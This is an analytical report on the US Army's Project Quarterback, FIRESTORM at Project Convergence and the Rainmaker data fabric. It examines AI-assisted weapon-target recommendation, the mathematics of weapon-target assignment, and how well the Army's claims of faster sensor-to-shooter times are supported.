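# Project Quarterback and the US Army's AI for Matching Weapons to Targets

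## The 2019 plan for an AI assistant to tank crews and commanders

Project Quarterback was a US Army effort, begun around September 2019, to build an AI assistant for armored warfare. The software would combine data from many battlefield sensors and advise tank crews and their commanders which weapon to use against which target. Almost everything known about the project comes from one article, Defense One's *The US Army Wants to Reinvent Tank Warfare with AI*, published in October 2019. The other mentions found for this report only repeat that article. The Defense One article quotes Kevin McEnery, deputy director of the Army's Next Generation Combat Vehicle Cross-Functional Team, and Lt. Col. Jay Wisham, one of the program's leaders.

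The combat vehicle team belongs to Army Futures Command, which has led the Army's modernization since 2018. The U.S. Army's *AFC highlights Project Convergence, latest initiatives* (2021) describes the command as working with both industry and universities. The team is cross-functional, meaning it brings together people from different parts of the Army to work on one modernization priority. It was formed in 2017 and is based in Warren, Michigan, near the car industry, according to the U.S. Army's *2020 2021 Weapon Systems Handbook*. It mainly works on a replacement for the Bradley troop carrier, robotic combat vehicles, and a light armored gun for infantry brigades. Heaton (2025), who writes for the team, put its staff at about 24. A group of that size directs other people's work more than it writes software, so Quarterback's developers were probably to come from outside the team.

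### Targeting cycles, sensors and shooters

Targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order and with what. A brigade has a few thousand soldiers and a division has several brigades. At both levels, the staff follows a repeating process called a targeting cycle. Officers decide which enemy assets matter most, send sensors to look for them, match each one to a weapon, get the match approved, and afterwards assess the damage so that the next cycle can start. Planning for expected targets in this way is called deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting is fitting a response to an unexpected target into a plan that is already under way.

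Sensor-to-shooter time is a narrower measure that applies to a single target. At an event published as *Project Convergence* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, an Army speaker described the problem as cutting the time between seeing a target and putting rounds on it. Other accounts end the measurement earlier, at the order to fire, so two sensor-to-shooter figures may not cover the same interval.

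How long a shot takes also depends on whether the gunner can see the target. In direct fire, gunners shoot at what they can see, as when a tank crew spots an enemy tank and fires. In indirect fire, a howitzer crew many kilometers away fires at coordinates that a scout, a drone or a tank crew has sent, and each handover takes time. Quarterback was meant to advise on both kinds of fire.

### What McEnery and Wisham described

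McEnery spoke at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center in Pittsburgh. The U.S. Army's *Army plans tech demos for ground combat vehicles at October event* gives the date as October 17, 2019. The event marked the end of a ten-year Army robotics research program, and most of the day was about robots.

McEnery complained that with the simple map displays in use, a brigade or division needed 96 hours to synchronize a targeting cycle. One goal was to cut that to 96 seconds "with the assistance of AI", Defense One reported.

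Cutting 96 hours to 96 seconds would be a 3,600-fold reduction. Because both figures use the same number, the goal looks more like a slogan than an engineering estimate. McEnery reported no test of it, and the project was only a few weeks old. The article doesn't explain how anyone measured the 96 hours, or in which military unit. The figure covers staff coordination across thousands of soldiers, so it has little bearing on how fast a tank crew fires at something in its sights, which already takes only seconds. Part of the four days probably goes to delays that faster data handling would not remove, such as waiting for a surveillance aircraft to become available or for another office to vet the target.

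The plan began with sensors, and McEnery's list of them was long. It took in aircraft, drones, ground robots, crewed vehicles, soldiers on foot, and electronic warfare and cyber units. Defense One added satellites, radar and the cameras in soldiers' goggles. These would detect an enemy and fix its location. McEnery then gave the AI four jobs:

1. Identify the threat.
2. Aggregate the report with data from other sensors.
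3. Distribute the result across the Army's command and control systems.
4. Recommend to commanders at each level the best platform to fire from.

His examples for the last job were an F-35 fighter, an extended-range cannon and a remote-controlled vehicle. They belong to different units, and the F-35 does not belong to the Army.

Errors in aggregation would spoil every later step. If a drone, a radar and a soldier's goggles all pick up the same tank, software that fails to merge the three reports shows three tanks, and the Army may fire three weapons at one tank. Merging also helps expose decoys. Doug Matty, then director of the Army's AI Task Force, discussed this general kind of fusion software, though not Quarterback itself, in Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence* (2021). If a radar return, a heat source and a visual image of a tank all come from one spot, the object is much more likely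 to be a real tank than an inflatable decoy. The second of McEnery's jobs calls for the same reasoning.

Wisham's examples came from closer to the fighting. In them, a crew has to choose the most efficient way to engage a target, given the probabilities of a hit and a kill, and consider whether it could request artillery or send its wingman, the tank it is paired with. He imagined the computer telling a tank commander, "Red One, our wingman should take that target instead of you", and giving the reasons. He said the person deciding might be a tank commander or a battalion commander.

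A tank commander and a battalion commander need different things from an AI assistant. A tank commander has one main gun and very little time, while a battalion commander has dozens of vehicles, can ask higher headquarters for more, and can usually wait a little. The article does not make clear which of them the Army meant to serve first, or whether one program could serve both. Wisham expected soldiers to trust a large decision aid more slowly than a simple tool.

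The team wanted such help because it was planning for fewer people to run more machines. One operator could control about two ground robots in 2019, and the Army wanted one operator to control a dozen. The Army's July 2020 draft requirements for the Bradley's successor also called for a crew of two instead of the usual commander, gunner and driver, Breaking Defense (2020) reported. With one fewer person, either the other two would have to work harder or software would have to do some of the work.

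### Choosing the weapon as a mathematical problem

Recommending weapons for targets has a long history in operations research, the mathematics of planning, where it is called weapon-target assignment. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a summary of Alexander Kline's dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, traces the problem to a 1958 paper by Manne. It was usually studied in missile defense, where a limited stock of interceptors had to be assigned to incoming missiles.

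The notation largely follows *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026). Each target $i$ has a value $V_i$, which measures how much its destruction matters. $D_j$ is the number of weapons of type $j$ available. The kill probability $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one weapon of type $j$ destroys target $i$. It combines Wisham's two quantities, the chance of a hit and the chance that a hit destroys the target. The unknown $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type $j$ to fire at target $i$.

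A target survives one shot with probability $1-p_{ij}$. If the shots are independent of each other, its chance of surviving all of them is the product of those terms. Multiplying by the target's value and adding up over all targets gives the expected value of whatever survives, and the task is to make that as small as possible:

$$\min_x \sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le D_j, \quad x_{ij} \in \{0,1,2,\dots\}$$

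The constraint keeps the plan from using more weapons than exist. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) attributes this minimizing form to the founding work in the field. Other authors maximize the expected damage, which is equivalent because the value destroyed and the value surviving always add up to the same total.

An invented example shows why the best plan can look wrong to the gunner. Target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 6. The Army has one cannon and one robotic vehicle, with one shot each. The cannon's kill probability is 0.8 against A and 0.7 against B, and the vehicle's is 0.7 against A and 0.2 against B.

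| Plan | Expected value destroyed | Expected value surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon at A, vehicle at B | 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Both at A | 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Both at B | 6 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 4.56 | 11.44 |
| Vehicle at A, cannon at B | 10 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.7 = 11.2 | 4.8 |

Sending the vehicle to A and the cannon to B yields 11.2. The obvious choice, giving the most valuable target its best weapon, sends the cannon to A and yields only 9.2, because the vehicle can barely hurt B. The better assignment loses one point at A, where 0.7 replaces 0.8, but gains three at B, where 0.7 replaces 0.2. In Wisham's imagined message to Red One, a crew with a good shot likewise hears that someone else should take it.

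The quality of the advice depends equally on the kill probabilities and the values assigned to the targets. If the vehicle's true kill probability against A were below 0.5, perhaps because of smoke or because A had heavier armor than the sensors indicated, the best plan would be the obvious one rather than the swap. If the commander thought A was worth more than 17.5, the best plan would be to fire both weapons at A and none at B. No sensor measures these values, so somebody has to set them before the software can recommend anything. The public account of Quarterback leaves out who that would have been.

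With two weapons and two targets, every plan can be checked by hand, but the number of plans grows very quickly. Twenty weapons that could each fire at any of ten targets give 10 to the 20th power combinations. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Most researchers therefore settle for fast methods that come close to the best answer, according to Mobility Engineering Technology. The formula above is also the static version, with one exchange of fire and a known list of targets. Dynamic versions add time. The variant called shoot-look-shoot is closer to a tank battle than the static version is. In it, the defender fires, sees what survived and fires again, so the plan has to hold some weapons back.

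Computers can still solve modest cases quickly. Laird (2016), in *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*, built a decision aid called Athena for ships under attack. It scored each possible pairing by the priority of the threat, the time left to engage it and the probability of destroying it, then searched for the best overall combination. With four weapon systems, 13 incoming targets and 312 possible pairings, an ordinary laptop needed two to three seconds. Laird's weapons were all on one ship and his program was given the target data, so the result does not carry over directly to a division spread across a countryside. But it suggests that the difficulty in McEnery's 96 seconds lay less in choosing the weapon than in getting trustworthy inputs from hundreds of sensors over radio links that may fail.

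Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), at the Army's own laboratory, saw another weakness in this approach. Their *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* reviewed several decades of military planning software and found that it tended to need a rigid, exact description of the problem. When a new weapon or tactic appeared, people had to rework the description by hand, which was slow and expensive. The researchers instead used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train an "artificial commander" on 8,000 simulated battles in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. It scored slightly better than a human player while losing fewer units, but the human baseline was limited to one player over 10 battles, compared with 100 test runs for the program.

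That project started in October 2019, the same month McEnery spoke, so both approaches were available to the Army. No published source found identifies Quarterback's algorithm. It could have been an optimizer like Laird's, a learning system, a set of hand-written rules or some mixture, and the project may have ended before anyone had to choose.

### The name in later Army documents

The available sources do not mention Quarterback after October 2019, and even that month's coverage is sparse. The U.S. Army's *Army advances robotics research* (2019) and AFCEA's *Perception, Manipulation and Teaming Generate Army Robotics Achievements* cover the same Pittsburgh event without mentioning Quarterback. Both focus on the robots, so the omission may mean little.

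The Army's AI Task Force's silence about Quarterback is more surprising. Its working staff had offices in the building where McEnery gave his talk. *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward* (Sheftick, 2019) was published by the Army's news service ten days before the talk. It describes the task force's software to recognize military vehicles in images, predict helicopter maintenance and help assign officers to jobs, but does not mention Quarterback. All eight of Army Futures Command's cross-functional teams, including the combat vehicle team, had visited the task force to look for uses of AI.

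Brig. Gen. Matt Easley, who headed the task force, came closer to the subject at an Army convention that month, though he did not use the name either. He told an audience that included Breaking Defense that the Army was exploring uses of AI that included aiming tank guns, planning artillery barrages and combining sensor feeds into a single picture. He also said that the teams had produced hundreds of ideas, that the Army could not have "50 AI solutions", and that the task force was merging related requests. Quarterback might have been absorbed into a shared effort of that kind, but no source says that it was.

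The U.S. Army's *Next Generation Combat Vehicle Technology* (2019), a budget request from March 2019, asked for $219 million for applied research on combat vehicles in fiscal year 2020. About $18.7 million of that was for artificial intelligence and machine learning, and about $1 million was for "intelligent fire control". The request came six months before Quarterback began, so these figures show what research money was available but not who paid for the project. The search found no later budget line, congressional testimony or developer's name connected with Quarterback.

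The U.S. Army handbook for 2020–2021 does not list Quarterback among the combat vehicle team's five programs, all of which are vehicles, or in its entry for the AI Task Force, by then renamed the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Narayanan and colleagues wrote in May 2021 that the Army had no AI-based, partly autonomous mission command tool able to work at a high tempo, and that planners' existing tools offered only rudimentary decision aids. This is the best evidence that nothing like the 2019 plan had reached soldiers by then, though their description might not cover a program that only gave advice.

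Parts of the plan appeared under other names. The AI Task Force had a project for spotting threats with networked sensors, which overlaps with the first two of McEnery's jobs. The U.S. Army's *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield* calls it Aided Threat Recognition from Mobile Cooperative and Autonomous Sensors. Software called FIRESTORM publicly demonstrated the recommending job in 2020. It suggested which weapon was best placed to hit a target, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*. Ross Coffman, the officer who led that exercise, was also the combat vehicle team's director. The shared people and purpose make a connection plausible, but no source found says that FIRESTORM was Quarterback renamed or that it used any of Quarterback's work. The team continued, and Heaton (2025), in *Chalfont Named Director of NGCV CFT*, reported the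 arrival of a new director in June 2025.

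## FIRESTORM at Yuma in 2020 and the claim of twenty seconds

FIRESTORM did in public much of what McEnery and Wisham had described a year earlier. The software recommended a weapon for each target at Project Convergence, which the Army held at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert in August and September 2020. This was the first in a series of large Army experiments in linking sensors, networks and weapons. FIRESTORM stands for FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations, and "fires" is the military's term for attacks with artillery, missiles and similar weapons.

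### Where FIRESTORM came from

FIRESTORM began outside the combat vehicle team. Engineers in New Jersey had worked on it for "a couple years" before the experiment, Coffman told C4ISRNET (2020). They were at Picatinny Arsenal's Armaments Center, where the Army develops guns and ammunition, and Ketula Patel managed the program. Coffman first heard of FIRESTORM in July 2019, about two months before Quarterback began, so it can't simply be Quarterback under a later name. He thought it needed some work and put scientists and money into it.

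Quarterback's name came up once more in September 2020, when Gen. Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said it had inspired Project Convergence, according to Army Times' *Inside Project Convergence* (2020). Coffman had told Murray about his team's work over the previous winter, and Murray concluded that the idea was "so much bigger than that."

Quarterback therefore led to the experiment, and FIRESTORM was the experiment's best-known software. Coffman was involved in both. He already knew about FIRESTORM when Quarterback started, so he may have meant to use it for Quarterback's recommendations, though no source found confirms this. Army Times described Quarterback as an effort to pair automated target recognition with future combat vehicles, which sounds more like identifying targets than choosing weapons. If any of Quarterback's work reached Yuma, it could just as well have been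 in the recognition software.

FIRESTORM was still a prototype. Murray and Hagner (2021) reported in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that it rose from level 3 to level 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness during the experiment. Level 3 is roughly a proof of concept in a laboratory, and level 6 is a prototype that works in a realistic setting. Soldiers at the Army's main training centers might not use anything like it for a decade, according to Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* (2020).

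### One cannon shot, step by step

The Army ran demonstrations for visitors on September 21 and 23, 2020, after about six weeks of work at Yuma. The scenario was an invasion in the year 2035. On September 23, ten operators directed the action from a small warehouse while generals, reporters and foreign officers watched the screens above them. C4ISRNET and Aviation Week both described the opening engagement:

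1. Satellites in low Earth orbit took images of the area where mock enemy air defense launchers stood.
2. The images went to a ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, more than 1,300 miles away. The station was a stand-in for TITAN, a system for processing targeting data that the Army was still developing.
3. An AI system called Prometheus fused the sensor data and identified the target.
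4. A TITAN operator sent a message to Yuma, and the target appeared in the Tactical Assault Kit, map software that shows friendly and enemy positions.
5. FIRESTORM, which worked inside the Tactical Assault Kit, recommended the Extended Range Cannon, a prototype howitzer.
6. Operators approved the recommendation with a few clicks, and the cannon fired at the target 40 kilometers away.

FIRESTORM entered only at the fifth step, and its advice depended on the accuracy of the identification it received. The Army first received a version of Prometheus in 2019, and an official at Yuma said its accuracy was still improving. In some engagements, operators sent a drone to check what Prometheus had found. Stars and Stripes, describing a similar shot two days earlier, credited FIRESTORM with identifying the target as well. C4ISRNET's account is more detailed, so Prometheus probably identified the targets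 in the satellite shots. Some of the praise for FIRESTORM may belong to the systems that supplied its information.

C4ISRNET reported that FIRESTORM chose a weapon by taking into account the terrain, the weapons available, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. *AI-Accelerated Attack* (Osborn, 2020) added the weather, and Murray and Hagner added the target's priority. Officials also said that FIRESTORM avoided shots that would interfere with aircraft, according to AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army’s Future*.

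How FIRESTORM weighed these factors is not public. Coffman called it a "computer brain", and Stars and Stripes wrote that it learned by repeated exposure, as a person does. But in AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021), Patel described it as a decision tree, a series of branching questions such as whether a weapon is in range and whether an aircraft is in the way. The 2020 version had only one "decision node", which AFCEA did not define. If the term means one branching question, the software at Yuma was much simpler than the list of factors suggests.

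FIRESTORM also had to keep two weapons from firing at the same target by accident. Without it, operators would have had to settle this by phone. Because all the pairings went through FIRESTORM, it could presumably detect that a target already had a weapon assigned and move on to the next. This works only if duplicate reports of the same target have already been merged. Under the formula for weapon-target assignment, firing two weapons at one valuable target is sometimes the best plan. The published accounts don't explain whether FIRESTORM could recommend that deliberately.

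### Trucks in place of combat vehicles

The last phase of the demonstration came closest to Quarterback's original subject, the armored crew. Coffman's team was still developing the robotic vehicles and the Bradley replacement, so the Army used Humvees and MRAPs (trucks armored against mines) in their place, according to Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill*.

Many of these trucks carry a remote weapon station, a roof-mounted gun that a soldier aims from inside with a screen and a joystick. Electric motors turn the gun, so a computer can aim it too. FIRESTORM sent a target's location over the radio network to the weapon station, which swung the gun toward the target. The Army calls this slew to cue. The gunner looked through the sights and decided whether to fire. Coffman told Breaking Defense that having the AI fire the weapon was "nowhere on the scope."

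Slew to cue saves the gunner the time spent searching for the target, but the gunner still has to finish aiming. If the reported location is off by 20 meters and the target is a kilometer away, the gun points about one degree to the side. That is close enough for the gunner to find the target in the sights but far too wide to hit it. A moving target will also have left the reported spot by the time the gun has turned.

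FIRESTORM combined different kinds of weapons in this phase. Aviation Week reported that a small drone spotted infantry fighting vehicles, and FIRESTORM directed soldiers to keep them under mortar fire until someone could hit them directly. The ground vehicles then attacked with direct fire, according to Osborn. This is fairly close to the computer Wisham described, which would help a crew choose among its own gun, its wingman and the artillery.

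By 2021 Patel described a smaller role for FIRESTORM inside a tank. She told AFCEA that it would not direct a tank's own direct fire, because a commander who sees a target should engage it as he or she thinks best. When a platoon faced more targets than it could handle, FIRESTORM would pass some of them to weapons outside the platoon. It could also warn a crew about enemies beyond its line of sight. This smaller role excludes Wisham's example of telling Red One to let the wingman shoot, at least when Red One can already see the target.

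All the weapons McEnery had named in 2019 had some counterpart at Yuma. The extended-range cannon was there as a prototype, and trucks stood in for the remote-controlled vehicle. The Marine Corps lent an F-35B. At first the jet could not communicate with ground troops, but by the end it could find targets for ground weapons and attack targets that ground observers had found, according to Murray and Hagner.

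### What the clocks measured

Project Convergence became famous for the claim that it cut a 20-minute process to 20 seconds. Murray was already using the 20-second figure before the demonstrations. In an online talk that CNAS's *Virtual Fireside Chat with General John M. Murray* (2020) lists for September 10, he said the Army had "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in less than 20 seconds. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reported this as an achievement. *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020), an Army News Service report on Murray's briefing that day, gave it as a goal for September 21 and 23. Both could be right if a few early runs had been that fast and the Army hoped to repeat them for its visitors.

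The figure of 32 seconds also dates from the exercise. The U.S. Army (2020) published it while the work at Yuma was still under way, in an article that quoted Patel and a computer scientist on her team, and AFCEA repeated it in 2021. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy gave a different figure, 45 seconds, at a Hudson Institute (2020) event two weeks after the demonstrations.

| Who gave the figure | When | Old time | New time | Where the clock starts and stops |
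|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray, in Breaking Defense | September 10, 2020 | Tens of minutes | Under 20 seconds | Satellite detection to shots fired |
| Coffman, in Breaking Defense | During the exercise | Tens of minutes | "Seconds" | Detecting a target to destroying it |
| U.S. Army | During the exercise | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Relaying sensor data to soldiers |
| Stars and Stripes | September 21, 2020 | Tens of minutes | Under one minute | Satellite detection to cannon fire |
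| Army officials, in C4ISRNET | September 23, 2020 | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage |
| McCarthy, at the Hudson Institute | October 7, 2020 | Minutes | 45 seconds or less | A call for fire, endpoints not given |
| Murray and Hagner | October 2021 | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | A call for fire, "from sensor to shooter" |

For the long cannon shot, the 20 seconds cannot include the shell's full flight to the target. Even at a constant 1,000 meters a second, roughly the muzzle speed of a long-range gun, a shell would take 40 seconds to travel 40 kilometers, and real shells slow down in flight. C4ISRNET reported that the steps from identifying the target to ordering the shot took less time than the shell's flight, which is consistent with 20 seconds but equally consistent with 40.

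The officials at Yuma said the 20-second time depended on the quality of the network and the number of hops, or relays, the data had to pass through. During the exercise, Coffman told Breaking Defense that his team was still collecting the data for an exact number. Murray was more cautious, telling Army Times that FIRESTORM put weapons on targets "at least 10 times faster." A tenfold improvement would cut 20 minutes to two minutes. Cutting it to 20 seconds is a sixtyfold improvement, and cutting it to 32 seconds is a little under fortyfold.

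I̶t̶ seems likely that some runs took well under a minute, since so many accounts agree on that.

 

The 20-minute figure is less well supported than the 20-second one, because none of the officials explained how anyone had measured it or with which unit. McCarthy told the Hudson Institute audience that it usually takes minutes to get the data to a decision maker, minutes more to clear the shot and minutes more to fire it. Clearing a shot means checking that no friendly troops, aircraft or civilians are in danger. Much of that work is already done on a closed test range with a planned scenario.

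Another part of the saving probably came from ordinary links between computers, which don't require AI. The team had expected operators to read data off one system and type it into another, but found that it could automate some of those transfers, Murray said in C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). To isolate FIRESTORM's contribution, the Army would have to run the same targets over the same network twice, once with FIRESTORM and once with officers choosing the weapons. No source found for this report describes such a test. None of these figures measures progress toward McEnery's 96 seconds, which was a goal for a whole staff's targeting cycle.

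### The misses and the missing data

Ashley Roque of the defense publication Janes watched the demonstration on September 23 and reported in *Lessons learned* (Roque, 2020) that the Army had "seemingly achieved" the 20-second objective, though the chain of events was at times hard to follow. She also saw a series of misfires, after which people in the room began to ask whether the network was at fault.

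In one case, a Gray Eagle drone found a target and sent a second Gray Eagle the order to drop a glide bomb, which the first was supposed to guide in over the network. The connection failed and the bomb missed. In another case, the extended-range cannon landed a shell right next to its target, but the shell did not explode. As far as the accounts show, neither failure came from a bad recommendation by FIRESTORM. The lost connection still matters for the time claims, because choosing a weapon in seconds achieves little if the next message doesn't arrive.

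The network had problems throughout the exercise. Links between ground and air were hard to set up, and crosswinds kept aircraft on the ground on many days, Murray told C4ISRNET. Coffman said the network was "not going to be sufficient to scale", AFCEA reported. An enemy would also try to jam it. The Army planned to add jamming and a live opposing force in 2021, according to Spoehr's *Project Convergence* (2020). The 2020 times therefore probably come from easier conditions than in a war. In *The Army's Project Convergence* (2020), the Congressional Research Service asked how the Army would find and engage distant targets if it lost its satellites or aircraft.

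The Army had gathered more than 3.5 million images of vehicles to train its target recognition algorithms, but Coffman called the software "brittle" and told Aviation Week that it needed more training, including for use while moving over rough ground.

The demonstrations were also small. Lacdan described a format of two sensors, two shooters and two targets, and Murray put the number of linked sensors and shooters at "less than a handful." An experienced officer can compare so few pairings in seconds. Yuma was therefore a fair test of whether the Army could pass data quickly between systems, which Coffman said was its purpose, but it provided little evidence on whether software chooses weapons better than people do.

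Spoehr, a defense analyst at the Heritage Foundation, warned that experiments like this tend to turn into demonstrations with predetermined results as they grow and attract attention. He thought the 2020 event was a genuine experiment, and the failures in front of reporters support his view. But engineers had spent weeks at Yuma rewriting the software, often overnight, to get these scenarios to work. AFCEA reported that ordinary soldiers were due to first use FIRESTORM in 2021. The September runs are weak evidence of how well it would have worked for them on targets its developers had not prepared for.

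No independent evaluation of FIRESTORM's performance at Yuma appears to be public. The Army should have detailed records, because its test command and its analysis center both took part, and Murray told Army Times that most of the roughly 500 people there were data collectors. The Congressional Research Service did not test the claims itself, and wrote that one experiment was "supposedly" finished within 20 seconds. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress, but the closest of its reports found, *Army Modernization* (2026), is about later battlefield networks.

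Even the developers had no figures on whether FIRESTORM chose well. Patel considered better choices as important as speed, because the software looked for the best weapon rather than any available one. Coffman told Stars and Stripes that it could save ammunition. But Patel told AFCEA in 2021, "Right now, we don't have quantified data." Her team planned to run simulations with many more targets in fiscal year 2022 and to score the weapons FIRESTORM selected. No results from those simulations turned up in the public sources.

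## Rainmaker, the 2021 tests and what followed to 2026

Software that recommends weapons needs more information about a target than its location. In 2020 the Army's networks often could not carry much more than that. Their message formats dated from the 1990s and had room for only a summary of a report. The Army hoped to fix this with a project called Rainmaker. The C5ISR Center, the Army's laboratory for communications and intelligence systems, ran the project from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland.

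### What an old message leaves out

Breaking Defense's *Project Rainmaker* quotes Upesh Patel, a senior engineer at the center (not the Ketula Patel who managed FIRESTORM). Upesh Patel explained that an old targeting message could easily identify a target as "a tank". Rainmaker could add that the tank had extra armor, or active protection, which defends against incoming missiles and rockets.

Details like these can change which weapon is best. In the earlier invented example with one cannon and one robotic vehicle, suppose target A has active protection, which cuts the vehicle's real kill probability from 0.7 to 0.4 and leaves the cannon's at 0.8. If the software's record for A lists only "a tank", it still sends the vehicle to A and the cannon to B, for an expected 8.2 points. If the record included the active protection, the software would send the cannon to A and the vehicle to B, for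 an expected 9.2. The operator has no easy way to spot the error, because the worse recommendation looks like a good one.

Rainmaker is a data fabric, a set of common standards and software interfaces that let otherwise incompatible systems share data. Breaking Defense reported that the easiest way to move data between two systems in a command post was often still to write it on a sticky note. With a common fabric, full records can pass from machine to machine without anyone retyping them. Engineers also have fewer links to build, and the difference grows with the number of systems. Linking every pair of 20 systems separately takes 190 links, while a common fabric takes one connection per system.

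The fabric also controls who sees what. Older systems often deny users a whole file if they lack clearance for any part of it. Rainmaker's "cell-based security" would hide only the restricted items. An Australian officer, for example, might see a tank's location and armor but not which satellite found it. This should help allies work together, though a hidden item could matter for choosing a weapon. If a sensor misidentifies a truck as a tank, the fabric can't correct the error and delivers it faster and to more people.

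Rainmaker moved and standardized data, while FIRESTORM recommended weapons. At Project Convergence 2020, Rainmaker had only a side test, in which it passed detailed targeting data from a simulated brigade command post in Washington State to a battalion command post at Yuma. Maj. Gen. Peter Gallagher, who led the Army's network modernization, stressed that other systems handled the targeting of live weapons. The well-known times from Yuma were therefore achieved without Rainmaker, on a network that the Army had put together for a small number of chosen systems. Gallagher called the wider goal of linking every sensor to any shooter "aspirational" and said it would never happen without a data fabric.

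### Rainmaker's planned delivery in 2023

Rainmaker began as a shipping container full of computers that the Army could take to a war zone. The defense contractor Engility worked on that version with the Army in 2010, according to AFCEA. The data fabric came later, with seed money from the Pentagon's intelligence office. By late 2020 the Army had given Palantir and General Dynamics Mission Systems about $2 million each to build prototype fabrics, which it was comparing with its own. Booz Allen Hamilton then announced that the Army had chosen it to build the fabric as Rainmaker's primary developer, according to Johnson's article for the trade site MeriTalk, apparently from April 2021.

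The Army wanted combat brigades to start receiving an early version of the data fabric in 2023. *Bridging the gap* (Heininger, 2021) reports that the Army was still comparing several fabrics in October 2021. One came from the Army's own researchers, and others came from industry and Army Cyber Command. The Army planned to deliver the fabric to units as part of the Command Post Computing Environment, software that brings a headquarters' separate programs together on one screen.

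By July 2022, the Army planned to combine "components" of Rainmaker with a Cyber Command system, so Rainmaker would no longer be the whole data fabric (Eimers, 2022, *Army's mission command convergence efforts laying foundation for tactical data fabric*). The first unit would get the new version of the command post software in 2024, a year later than the original target for Rainmaker.

No source found confirms that any unit received Rainmaker in 2023 or 2024. Some of its code may well be in use inside the command post software, but the Army appears to have missed its 2023 fielding date. The Army has since hired other companies to build a new common data layer, and its June 2026 announcement of that work does not mention Rainmaker.

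### FIRESTORM's second year

Ketula Patel's team planned a much harder test of FIRESTORM for Project Convergence 2021, which ran in October and November at Yuma and at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021) describes the plans:

- The decision tree would grow from one decision node to many, and the team would check whether its recommendations were right.
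- FIRESTORM would exchange data with about 20 other systems, including the Air Force's battle management network and an Army air defense workstation.
- Ordinary soldiers would use it for the first time and give feedback.
- Engineers were connecting it to the Abrams, the Army's main tank.

Adding nodes makes the software more useful but much harder to check. If each node is a yes-or-no question, a full tree ten questions deep has 1,024 possible outcomes, and a few weeks of live fire can test only a small share of them. This is presumably why Patel also wanted simulations. FIRESTORM was mature mainly on Linux laptops, and the version for the Android devices that soldiers carry lagged in recommending weapons.

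The Abrams work is the closest FIRESTORM is known to have come to the tank crews Quarterback was meant for. Patel's reasons for keeping FIRESTORM out of a tank commander's direct fire were self-defense and the risk of shooting friendly troops. A commander who can see the target may be killed within seconds, and may know something the map does not show, such as that a friendly vehicle has just driven into the line of fire.

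The limit Patel described applies to targets that the commander has already found, so it is consistent with the 2020 demonstrations of slew to cue, which helps a gunner find a target that someone else has reported. But Fox News reported that the vehicles at Yuma "were directed to engage in direct fire missions" on the basis of FIRESTORM's assessments. If that account is accurate, FIRESTORM was also helping to decide which vehicles should attack in 2020, a role that Patel's description leaves out for tank crews. The Army may have grown more cautious, or it may have applied different rules to a staged attack with stand-in vehicles.

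### What the later experiments reported

The published results of the 2021 experiment contain very little about FIRESTORM. Thompson (2022) summarized the Army's findings in *Army's Project Convergence emphasizes importance of synced technologies*. Researchers and operators had tested more than 110 systems, with over 300 observers, data collectors and analysts. The main lesson was that the services needed common data standards. The summary includes no accuracy figure, engagement time or soldier feedback for FIRESTORM.

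*AI-enabled ground combat vehicles demonstrate agility and synergy at PC21* (Thompson, 2021), an Army report on the same event, doesn't name FIRESTORM either. It describes a thermal camera and recognition software that found targets and sent images to a command center, where people decided what to do. FIRESTORM could have been running in the background, since the Armaments Center, where it is based, took part in the experiment.

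One article, The National Interest's *The Army Has Perfected New War Tactics During Its 'Campaign of Learning'*, credits FIRESTORM with pairing sensors and shooters "in a matter of seconds" in 2021. But the article also describes satellite target data going from Washington State to Yuma, which was the centerpiece of the 2020 demonstration. It probably mixes up the two years, so it is weak evidence that FIRESTORM passed its harder test.

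The Army used FIRESTORM again in the fall of 2022, when British and Australian troops joined the experiment in California. Lacdan (2022) reports in *Project Convergence 2022* that US sensors detected an enemy and participants sent the information through FIRESTORM to Australian forces, who could then decide whether to attack. Lacdan does not say whether FIRESTORM also recommended a weapon. No later use of FIRESTORM was found.

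The 2022 event also showed that a fast recommendation may achieve little on its own. Gen. James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, called the way the services managed shared airspace an "industrial age approach". Air & Space Forces Magazine asked what the point was of finding and engaging targets faster if clearing the skies then took hours. FIRESTORM's developers knew about the problem, and one feature they hoped to refine with commanders' help was predicting how long air clearance would take.

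At the Capstone 4 event in March 2024, Alex Miller, science adviser to the Army's chief of staff, said that data was reaching weapons crews "two orders of magnitude" faster than at the first Project Convergence, which literally means a hundred times faster. A hundredfold cut from the 20 seconds claimed in 2020 would leave a fifth of a second, too little time for a person to approve anything. Miller must therefore have been measuring something narrower, such as a single data transfer, or comparing with a slower process than the one the Army had advertised.

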